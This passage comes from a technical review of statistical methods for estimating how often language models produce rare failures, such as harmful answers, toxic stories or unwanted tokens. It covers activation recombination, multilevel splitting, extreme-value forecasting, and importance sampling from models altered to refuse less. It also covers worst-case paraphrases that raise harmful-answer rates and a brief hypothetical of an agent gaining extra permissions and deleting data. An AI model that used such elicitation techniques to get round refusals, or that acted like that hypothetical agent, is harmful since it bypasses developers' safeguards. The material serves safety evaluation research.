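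The importance weights also require the normalising constant of $q$, which MHIS estimates from the average of $e^{-M_t/T}$ along the chains. This kind of average failed badly in the side-wind example, but Wu and Hilton report that most of the error in MHIS comes from other steps.

### Recombining activations

Both searches give an estimate of zero if they never find a failing prompt. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because the outputs behave as if random.

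The third method, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), therefore uses the model's last internal activation instead of looking for failures. This activation is a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes all its logits.

1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the activations.
2. *Whiten* them, which means transforming the coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
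3. Find the shortest whitened activation for which the target token would win, and note its direction.
4. Split every recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations for which the target wins.

The 65,536 prompts give 4.3 billion combinations. The program doesn't have to test each one, because the winning parts for a given remainder form a single interval.

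Suppose the wind in the side-wind example is the sum of two independent gusts of equal strength, scaled to keep its standard deviation at 1. A thousand runs would contain a failure only about 3 per cent of the time, but recombining their gusts gives a million pairs, of which about 32 on average produce a wind above the threshold of 4. The pairs reuse the same gusts, so they are much less informative than a million fresh runs. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 97,000 runs with recombining, compared with 3.2 million for naive Monte Carlo.

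If only one of the gusts mattered, recombining would not help. Wu and Hilton calculate that an even split needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples to reliably produce a positive estimate, and a split in which one part counts twice as much needs about $p^{-5/9}$. At $p = 10^{-9}$, that is about 32,000 and 100,000 samples, instead of a billion.

The gusts were assumed to be independent, but whitening only removes the correlation between parts of an activation, and uncorrelated parts can still tend to be extreme on the same prompts. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples, it stopped improving while it was still worse than the searches, so assuming independence causes an error that more samples don't remove.

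### The first comparison

To compare estimates across several orders of magnitude, Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

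An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, and the searches often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate $\hat p$ with $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$ and chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss on other tokens with known probabilities. Someone testing a real system would not know those probabilities. The fit also removes any systematic error, so the results measure how well a method distinguishes common tokens from rare ones more than whether its raw estimates are right.

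They tested transformers with one, two and four layers. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each method about 65,536 runs of the model. A one-in-a-million token has only a 6 per cent chance of appearing even once in that many runs of naive Monte Carlo. They represented naive Monte Carlo by the best constant estimate, which assigns the same probability to every token. The table gives the average loss.

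| Layers | Best constant | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both searches beat QLD at every size. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, which Wu and Hilton attribute to interactions between tokens in larger models. Results on one of the distributions support this explanation. Its prompts pair letters with words, such as "A for" followed by a random word beginning with A, and end with a random letter and "for". If that letter appeared earlier, the natural answer is the word paired with it, which depends on two positions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on these prompts, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS.

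Even the best estimates were rough. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about 5 after the fit, compared with 14 for the best constant. The budget also favored the searches more than it appears to, because they need gradients and a fresh set of runs for each target token, while QLD can reuse the same runs for all 256.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu also work with activations, but use multilevel splitting instead of recombining parts. Their method, GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting), records 65,536 activations from random prompts, whitens them and fits a probability distribution to the result. It then gradually raises the required score, which is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, until the target's logit is the highest.

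The population has 2,000 activations, and the top 40 per cent are kept at each level, so estimating a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels. Between levels, each activation makes 900 MALA moves, using a gradient that comes from the fitted distribution, not from the score. This gradient keeps the activations typical of the model, while the rising levels push them towards failure. Each move requires only the last step of the model's computation, but one estimate takes about 40 million moves. On the two-layer model, an estimate took about seven minutes, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for the searches.

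The method measures how often the target token would score highest if activations followed the fitted distribution, which may differ from how often it does on real prompts. Parulekar and Liu fit an independent Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, to each coordinate. Its tails get heavier as its *degrees of freedom* decrease. They chose it because it gave better estimates for more common tokens, with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$.

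That choice can change the answer by orders of magnitude. For 12 target tokens on prompts made of hexadecimal characters, Parulekar and Liu counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low: none with 3 degrees of freedom, 8 per cent with the 5 they normally use, 50 per cent with 10, and 92 per cent with a normal distribution. The same changes made little difference on two other kinds of prompt. Poor mixing doesn't seem to cause the low estimates, because the scores became nearly independent within tens of moves. Letting the coordinates be extreme together removed the remaining severe underestimates at 5 degrees of freedom, so the independence assumption is partly responsible here too.

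Extreme activations may also be impossible to produce with any prompt, so a tester who wants an example of a failure would still have to search for one among real inputs.

### When underestimates cost more

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score raw estimates, including zeros, without a fit that uses the true answers. Their *shifted-power loss* is

$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

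The integral adds up the error between the truth and the estimate, with more weight on values near zero. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front gives equal relative errors about the same loss for common and rare tokens. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. The losses below ignore the small effect of $\varepsilon$.

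| Estimate | Cost at α = 1.5 | Cost at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The choice of $\alpha$ decides which method comes out ahead. These are the average losses over all eight distributions.

| Layers | α | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
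| 2 | 1.5 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 312,000 | 83,800 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD usually overestimates, which adds little to the loss at $\alpha = 2$. GA-AMLS estimates are generally closer to the truth but occasionally far too low. On English words with the one-layer model, GA-AMLS has a lower loss than QLD at $\alpha = 1.5$ (16 versus 27) but a much higher one at $\alpha = 2$ (1,184 versus 3.8). A single estimate out of 256 that was about 300,000 times too low would be enough to produce the loss of 1,184.

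A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side, but QLD doesn't always do so. At $\alpha = 2$, no overestimate in this range can incur a penalty of more than about 20, so QLD's average penalties of 857 and 2,017 must come from severe underestimates.

The searches fell from first place in the earlier comparison to last in this one, mainly because no fit corrected their estimates of zero. At $\alpha = 2$, an estimate of zero adds a penalty of about 3,000 for a token with probability $10^{-9}$ and about 30 million for one with probability $10^{-5}$. These penalties depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, so the searches' averages show little except that the searches often found nothing. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved the method's results.

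They did not include a constant guess in the comparison. Answering $10^{-7}$ for every token is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, so its loss is at most 16.2 at $\alpha = 1.5$, lower than any average in the table. At $\alpha = 2$, Wu and Hilton's best constants scored about 2.5 on the same kind of loss. A constant guess works only because the benchmark limits the range of probabilities in advance, and it doesn't distinguish one token from another. But its low loss shows how much a few very large errors can outweigh a method's accurate estimates in the average.

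GA-AMLS had its clearest advantage on the rarest tokens. On the two-layer model at $\alpha = 1.5$, it scored 18 against QLD's 108 (lower is better) for tokens that appeared between 5 and 19 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs. QLD did better on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, scoring 15 against GA-AMLS's 89.

### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Jones and colleagues use an evaluation set to forecast the risk from a much larger number of queries. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if every answer in the evaluation was harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the evaluation to the even riskier ones that a larger deployment would contain.

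The extrapolation relies on *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes as the number of draws grows. For one of them, the *Gumbel distribution*, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high level falls in a straight line as the level rises. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is now the elicitation probability. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation,

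$$\ln \Pr[\psi(X) > \psi] \approx a\psi + b,$$

and extend it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-5}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-3}$. The tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 has a probability above $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 has a probability above $10^{-1.08}$, or 8.3 per cent.

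The theorem doesn't establish which of the three shapes applies or how many queries it takes for the line to become straight. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training grows. This argument is fairly loose, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and tested two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they usually tested for one specific harmful sentence, because its probability can be calculated in a single run of the model. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries would produce the behaviour.

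The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Those averages include some very poor forecasts, but 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of how many queries exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate. For the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, the typical error was a factor of about 6, compared with several thousand for the normal fit.

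Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that was closer to real use, sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether a key word appeared anywhere in them. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reporting the highest value in the evaluation set. However, the deployments had at most 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain the key word without being usable.

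Some deployments need no extrapolation. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is about $1 - F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues tested this formula on 309 harmful questions with 25 paraphrases each. Using 30 per cent of the 7,725 queries, they reliably predicted the risk from the rest. If paraphrases of the same question fell on both sides of the split, this was easier than predicting the risk from new questions. The formula also gives zero for any risk level above the highest one in the evaluation set, whereas extrapolating along the straight line can still give a forecast there.

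*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when that line gives a wrong estimate. The line is accurate only if the tail stays straight, and the tail of a normal distribution bends downward. In the side-wind example, one wind in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through those two points gives a failure probability of $6.4 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the true value. If the tail were heavier than the line, the estimate would be too low.

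Extrapolating a line through the top ten scores tends to give forecasts that are too high, even when the tail is perfectly straight. The usual formula assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a probability of 1 in 1,001, but on a log scale that score is on average rarer, so the forecast rises too quickly. This may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the highest risk only 34 per cent of the time.

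The evaluation set must also contain the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one query in 10,000 uses a trick that always makes the model fail, a set of 1,000 queries has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The other queries may contain no information about the trick, in which case no method of fitting the line can predict these failures.

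Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues' evaluation sets were more likely to contain every important kind of query because they had generated all the queries for a topic in the same way. On real prompts, a forecast of low risk is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

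## How often does a language model fail on one fixed prompt?

Jones and colleagues' forecasts need a failure probability for each query, and measuring that probability is a rare-event problem of its own, because a chat model picks its tokens at random and can answer the same prompt in many ways. An answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $c$ has probability

$$p(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}),$$

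where $y_{<t}$ is the part already written. The prompt's failure probability is the total probability of all the answers that the judge counts as failures.

The failure rate also depends on the *sampling temperature*. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens more strongly. At temperature zero, known as *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most likely token, so a prompt either always fails or never does. One greedy run shows which is the case, but users may get many other answers at higher temperatures.

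Angell and colleagues tested four models besides Llama-3.1-8B on their 313 harmful questions, sampling at temperature 1. The table shows the share of questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Parameters | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 1.6% | 63.9% |
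| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 7 billion | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding shows no difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With a few samples per question, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. Leaving aside the judge's mistakes, even the last column is an undercount, because a failure with a probability of $10^{-4}$ has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. Producing that column also took more than three million answers per model.

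### The ideal choice of each token

Let $\psi(y_{<t})$ be the chance that an answer beginning with $y_{<t}$ ends in failure. Before the first token, $\psi$ is the failure probability itself, and after the last one it is 0 or 1. In between, it is an average over the next token $u$:

$$\psi(y_{<t}) = \sum_u p(u \mid c, y_{<t})\,\psi(y_{<t}u).$$

A tester who knew $\psi$ could sample from the failure distribution directly, by drawing each token with probability

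$$q(u \mid c, y_{<t}) = p(u \mid c, y_{<t})\,\frac{\psi(y_{<t}u)}{\psi(y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9 per cent of the time and with an agreement 0.1 per cent of the time. One in a million answers that open with a refusal turns harmful, and so does one in ten that open with an agreement. The failure probability is then about $1.01 \times 10^{-4}$. Since 99 per cent of harmful answers open with an agreement, the ideal sampler would open with an agreement 99 per cent of the time.

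Calculating $\psi$ exactly is infeasible. GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) approximates $\psi$ with learned *twist functions*. The method extends many partial answers together, copying those with high twist values and dropping others. It resembles multilevel splitting, but it ranks a partial answer by its expected outcome, whereas a judge's score would mostly reflect how bad the text already is.

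Yang, Mittal and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that when a failure either happens or doesn't, learning the twist functions requires examples of the failure. Ordinary sampling won't supply any if the failure is rare enough. Four methods from 2026 don't use twist functions.

### Cutting answers and regrowing them

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, run MCMC on whole answers. Their target is the model's own distribution, tilted towards high scores:

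$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p(y \mid c)\,e^{\beta s(y)}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

One step of the chain goes as follows.

1. Pick a random position in the current answer $y$.
2. Keep the text before it and let the model write a new ending, which gives $y'$.
3. Accept $y'$ with probability $\min\!\left(1, e^{\beta(s(y')-s(y))}\right)$, and otherwise keep $y$.

If $\beta$ is 1 and the new ending lowers the score by 2, the chain accepts it 14 per cent of the time. The model's probabilities don't appear in step 3 because they cancel. A more likely ending has a higher target density, but the model also proposes it more often by the same factor. When the answers differ in length, the rule also includes a factor of the old length divided by the new length.

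The chains alone can't give a failure probability, for the reason that applied to robots: $Z(\beta)$ is unknown. Dorman and colleagues therefore run chains at several values of $\beta$ and pool the samples with the *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio*, which extends bridge sampling to many densities at once. If a share $\alpha_k$ of the pooled samples comes from tilt $\beta_k$, each sample gets the weight

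$$w(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{\beta_k s(y)}/Z(\beta_k)}.$$

The failure probability is the average of $w$ over all the samples, counting those that don't fail as zero. Each $Z(\beta_k)$ must equal the average of $w(y)\,e^{\beta_k s(y)}$ over all the samples, and a program solves these equations together. In the side-wind example, tilts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give five overlapping bell curves that cover the range from calm air to the threshold. In an equal mixture of the five, a wind of 4 has a weight of 0.00096.

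Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, which continued a fixed opening for 100 tokens. The unwanted outcome was hard-to-read text, which they measured with the automated readability index. This index rises with letters per word and words per sentence. The chains passed through ten tilts in each direction, with 40,000 steps at each. They discarded the first tenth of the steps at each tilt, along with any tilt at which parallel chains differed too much.

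Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, the method estimated densities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could show. The true values of densities this low are unknown. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates by almost their full size, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that the estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. Many of the least readable texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, and the model gave them surprisingly high probabilities. A program could filter such texts with little computation by counting repeated tokens while the model is still generating.

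The method needs only a score and the model's completions, including continuations of partly written answers. The score must have more than two levels, because with a yes-or-no judge nothing guides the chain towards its first failure. In that case, Dorman and colleagues suggest a substitute score, such as a count of suspicious words.

The chain also seldom changes how an answer begins. In a 100-token answer, a random cut falls within the first five tokens only 5 per cent of the time. Such an early cut discards nearly everything that gave the old answer its high score, so the chain usually rejects the new answer. This could be a serious weakness for harmful requests, because the opening words often determine whether a chat model refuses.

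### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with its internal activations altered to make it refuse less often. As with SPAIS, the importance weight is a product, here with one factor per token. Harmless answers count as zero in the average.

A stronger alteration produces harmful answers more often, but those answers are less like the original model's, so the weights become more unequal. One way to limit this is to mix some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal at every token, as in Lipkis and Agogino's 5 per cent mixture, which caps each token's weight. Another is to let the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so that every later token has a weight of 1. This suits failures that depend mostly on the opening, as in the example of the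 refusal and the agreement.

Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the 313 questions to choose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point, then apply the same settings to all of them. Between 500 and 1,000 answers from the altered model generally gave the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. The method also did at least as well as naive Monte Carlo on two milder failures, flattery and made-up facts, in two of the models. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

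This check covers only failures that are fairly common by the standards of rare-event sampling. At a probability of $10^{-3}$, 10,000 ordinary answers contain about ten failures, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly half to twice the true value. At $10^{-4}$, they contain about one. The comparison also leaves out every question for which the 10,000 answers contained no failure. A question with a true probability of $10^{-5}$ would be included only if it happened to produce a failure, and its reference value would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which this experiment can't check.

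### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues train the proposal. They start from a copy of the model and adjust its weights to raise the average of

$$S(y) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(q(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

over the proposal's own outputs. The *surrogate* $S$ rewards progress towards the failure and must have a gradient. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' token probabilities, which penalises the proposal for moving away from the original.

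Both terms matter because of how the error depends on the proposal. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's outputs that fail, and let $e$ be the effective sample size of those failures divided by their number. For $N$ outputs,

$$(\text{relative error})^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{re} - 1\right).$$

Making failures common raises $r$. But if the proposal produces a few kinds of failure far too often, the others get very large weights and $e$ falls sharply. The training program estimates the effective sample size from each batch, raising $\lambda$ when the estimate is too low and lowering $\lambda$ when the estimate is too high. Once a tenth of the outputs fail, the target for $e$ is 0.1.

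If 30 per cent of outputs fail and the true value of $e$ is 0.1, the formula gives an error of about 50 per cent for 128 outputs. The errors in the experiments were often much larger, probably because the proposal seldom produces the failures with the largest weights, a problem that Yang and colleagues describe. A batch usually contains none of these failures, so the estimate of $e$ is too high.

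Their main experiments use a deliberately simple event, that a chosen token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens after the prompt "Once upon a time". The event has no safety meaning, but its probability can be measured very precisely. For a token $v$,

$$p = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} p(v \mid c, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not appeared yet}\}\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens generated. Every ordinary output adds something to this average, even if $v$ never appears in it. About a million outputs gave the probability of the rarest token for GPT-2 Small, $3.97 \times 10^{-9}$, with an error of 0.74 per cent. Counting appearances would take nearly five trillion outputs to do as well. The importance sampler doesn't get to use this shortcut. It sees only whether the token appeared.

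To compare methods, Yang and colleagues introduce the *quantile log error*. They repeat an estimate many times, compute

$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{\hat p}{p}\right|$$

for each repetition and take the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that 95 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. The relative mean-square error treats zero far more kindly, giving it a loss of 1 where an estimate ten times too high gets 81. Unlike the losses that Wu and Hilton and Parulekar and Liu average over tokens, a percentile also doesn't depend on how extreme the few worst estimates are. This has a drawback. A method that always misses half of the failure probability has a quantile log error of only 0.3.

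A quantile log error of 1 is a loose standard. Naive Monte Carlo meets it with about $3/p$ outputs, enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. For ten tokens with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token outputs of GPT-2 Small, naive Monte Carlo needs about 92 million outputs on average, compared with 1,103 for the trained proposal. Including training time, the trained proposal was 949 times as efficient. In this probability range, the average efficiency gain exceeded 800-fold at all three output lengths and at every stricter accuracy tested.

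The gains were smaller on the larger model, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters). Similar events in ten-token outputs required 1,445 outputs from the proposal, compared with 349 for GPT-2 Small. The gains were also smaller for events made of several tokens. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, the best gain was 35-fold including training. It fell to 11-fold when they could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover every order.

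Training isn't worthwhile for common failures. Training took 213 seconds on one graphics processor for ten-token outputs, long enough to draw about 46,000 ordinary outputs. By the factor-of-ten standard, naive Monte Carlo is therefore faster for failures more common than about one in 15,000.

Yang and colleagues also ran Dorman and colleagues' method on five tokens, with 38 per cent more computing time than their own.

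| Reference probability | Trained proposal | Cutting and regrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 6.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The MCMC method found no events rarer than about $10^{-5}$, and the usual convergence checks did not detect the problem. Yang and colleagues attribute this limit to the small, local changes that the chain makes. The tilts may also have been too weak, since the chains hit the second token only about six times as often as ordinary sampling would, and all five tokens shared one schedule of tilts. A stronger tilt might have found rarer events, so this test probably doesn't establish the method's limit.

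The trained proposal also had an unusually good surrogate, the average log probability of the token that defined the event, but a real failure has no such number. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the deletion command alone. That would waste some outputs on harmless deletions, which the final count sets to zero. Using a surrogate that ignores one route to the failure is a more serious mistake, as with DiffTilt's learned score.

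### Copying promising answers

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which changes only how many times the model continues each partial answer, not the model itself. The method starts $N$ answers, each with a weight of $1/N$.

1. Let the model extend every partial answer to the next checkpoint.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups with similar prospects of failing.
3. Give each group about the same number of places in the next round, so that the total stays at $N$.
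4. Fill a group's $n$ places by drawing from its members with probability proportional to weight. Each copy gets the weight $W/n$, where $W$ is the group's total.
5. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose eight partial answers each have a weight of 1/8, and seven look like refusals while one has begun to comply. If each group gets four places, the seven refusals become four with a weight of 7/32 each, and the other answer becomes four copies with a weight of 1/32 each. The model then continues the dangerous opening four times instead of once. Each harmful continuation adds 1/32 to the estimate, whereas it would add 1/8 in an ordinary sample of eight.

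The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, though poor groups make it noisier. A member with weight $w_i$ fills each of the $n$ places with probability $w_i/W$ and receives weight $W/n$ each time it does. Its expected total weight is $n \times (w_i/W) \times (W/n) = w_i$, the same as before.

Ideally, each group would contain partial answers with similar values of $\psi$. Early in an answer there is little text to judge, so the judge's score is a weak guide to $\psi$. Liu and colleagues therefore group partial answers by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's score later.

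They tested this on TinyStories-33M with a classifier that flags toxic stories. They estimated a reference probability of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$ by ordinary sampling of about a million stories from one prompt. They then made 40 estimates with each method, using 14,336 samples per estimate. The last column shows how many ordinary samples one of the method's samples is worth. Liu and colleagues give this figure for their own method, and the figures in the last two rows come from the same formula.

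| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Gain over naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 |
| Altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 |

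Liu and colleagues rank the methods by how close their averages came to the reference. But the reference is based on only about 13 toxic stories, so it has an error of about 28 per cent, and the averages have errors of 25 per cent or more. The standard deviations are better evidence, and they suggest a real but small gain for the best grouping, though it was one of several they tried. They also suggest that the altered model did worse than naive Monte Carlo here, although Angell and colleagues reported a saving of 10 to 20 times on harmful questions. A method's efficiency in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

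On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble's estimates were closer to the reference than those of the two methods it was compared with, in all three categories in the main results. Failures were common in two of these categories, at 2.6 and 3.8 per cent. With the same 1,024 samples, naive Monte Carlo estimates should vary about as much as the weighted ensemble's in the 2.6 per cent category and slightly less in the 3.8 per cent category. In the third category, where the failure probability was 0.25 per cent, the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was less than half of naive Monte Carlo's, though this comes from only five repetitions.

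The weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after sampling. For another prompt, Liu and colleagues reused the old samples after lowering the toxicity threshold, which raised the reference probability from $4.4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.9 \times 10^{-4}$. The best weighted ensembles were still within about 2 per cent of the new value, but the altered model and twisted sequential Monte Carlo underestimated it by about 60 per cent because their samples had concentrated on the original kind of failure. Developers often revise their judges, so reusing samples could save them a lot of repeated work.

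### What each method needs

The methods differ in how much access they need and in how rare a failure anyone has checked them on.

| Method | Requirements | Largest model tested | Strongest check of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting and regrowing (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions and a graded score | GPT-2 Small, about 120 million parameters | Precise references; found nothing below about 10⁻⁵ |
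| Altered model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights, a judge, examples of harmful requests and some failures | Phi-4, 14 billion | 10,000 ordinary answers per question, down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a surrogate with a gradient, but no examples of failure | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion | Precise references, down to about 10⁻⁹ |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | A score for partial answers; activations for the best results | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion | A million ordinary stories, at about 10⁻⁵ |

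Only the trained proposal has produced accurate estimates for very rare events, and those events were single tokens and short combinations of tokens. Tests on harmful answers matter more, but they have had to use failures common enough to count directly.

### Rewording the prompt

A failure probability for one prompt applies only to that exact wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each harmful question, without trying to trick the model under test. The estimated probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Phi-4, the estimate was $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase.

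The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the result needs a separate check. Angell and colleagues drew 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 original questions and to each question's worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11 per cent of the original questions and 61 per cent of the paraphrases got at least one harmful answer. The shares were 5 and 31 per cent for Phi-4, and 17 and 64 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst paraphrases therefore do produce harmful answers more often than the original questions, even if some of the individual estimates are wrong.

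They used these same importance-sampling estimates both to make their successful predictions for unseen queries and to check them, so the test can't reveal an error that affects every estimate in the same way. The estimates do have an advantage over the ones Jones and colleagues mostly used, because they cover every harmful answer, not just one specified sentence.

### Frontier models and long tasks

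None of the models in these tests is a frontier model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tests two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with ten open-weight models. However, it varies the prompt and uses greedy decoding, so all the randomness comes from the input. Its method, RareTrap, draws a short list of normally distributed numbers and uses a small open model to convert it into a string of tokens. It then applies subset simulation to the numbers, which requires only the target model's replies.

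For the frontier models, a failure was an excessively long answer. RareTrap found such answers and estimated their probability with as few as 200 runs. An estimate from 200 runs is rough, since even ideal splitting would have an error of about 50 per cent at a probability of $10^{-3}$. The prompts are also unlike anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a controlled way to compare models and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

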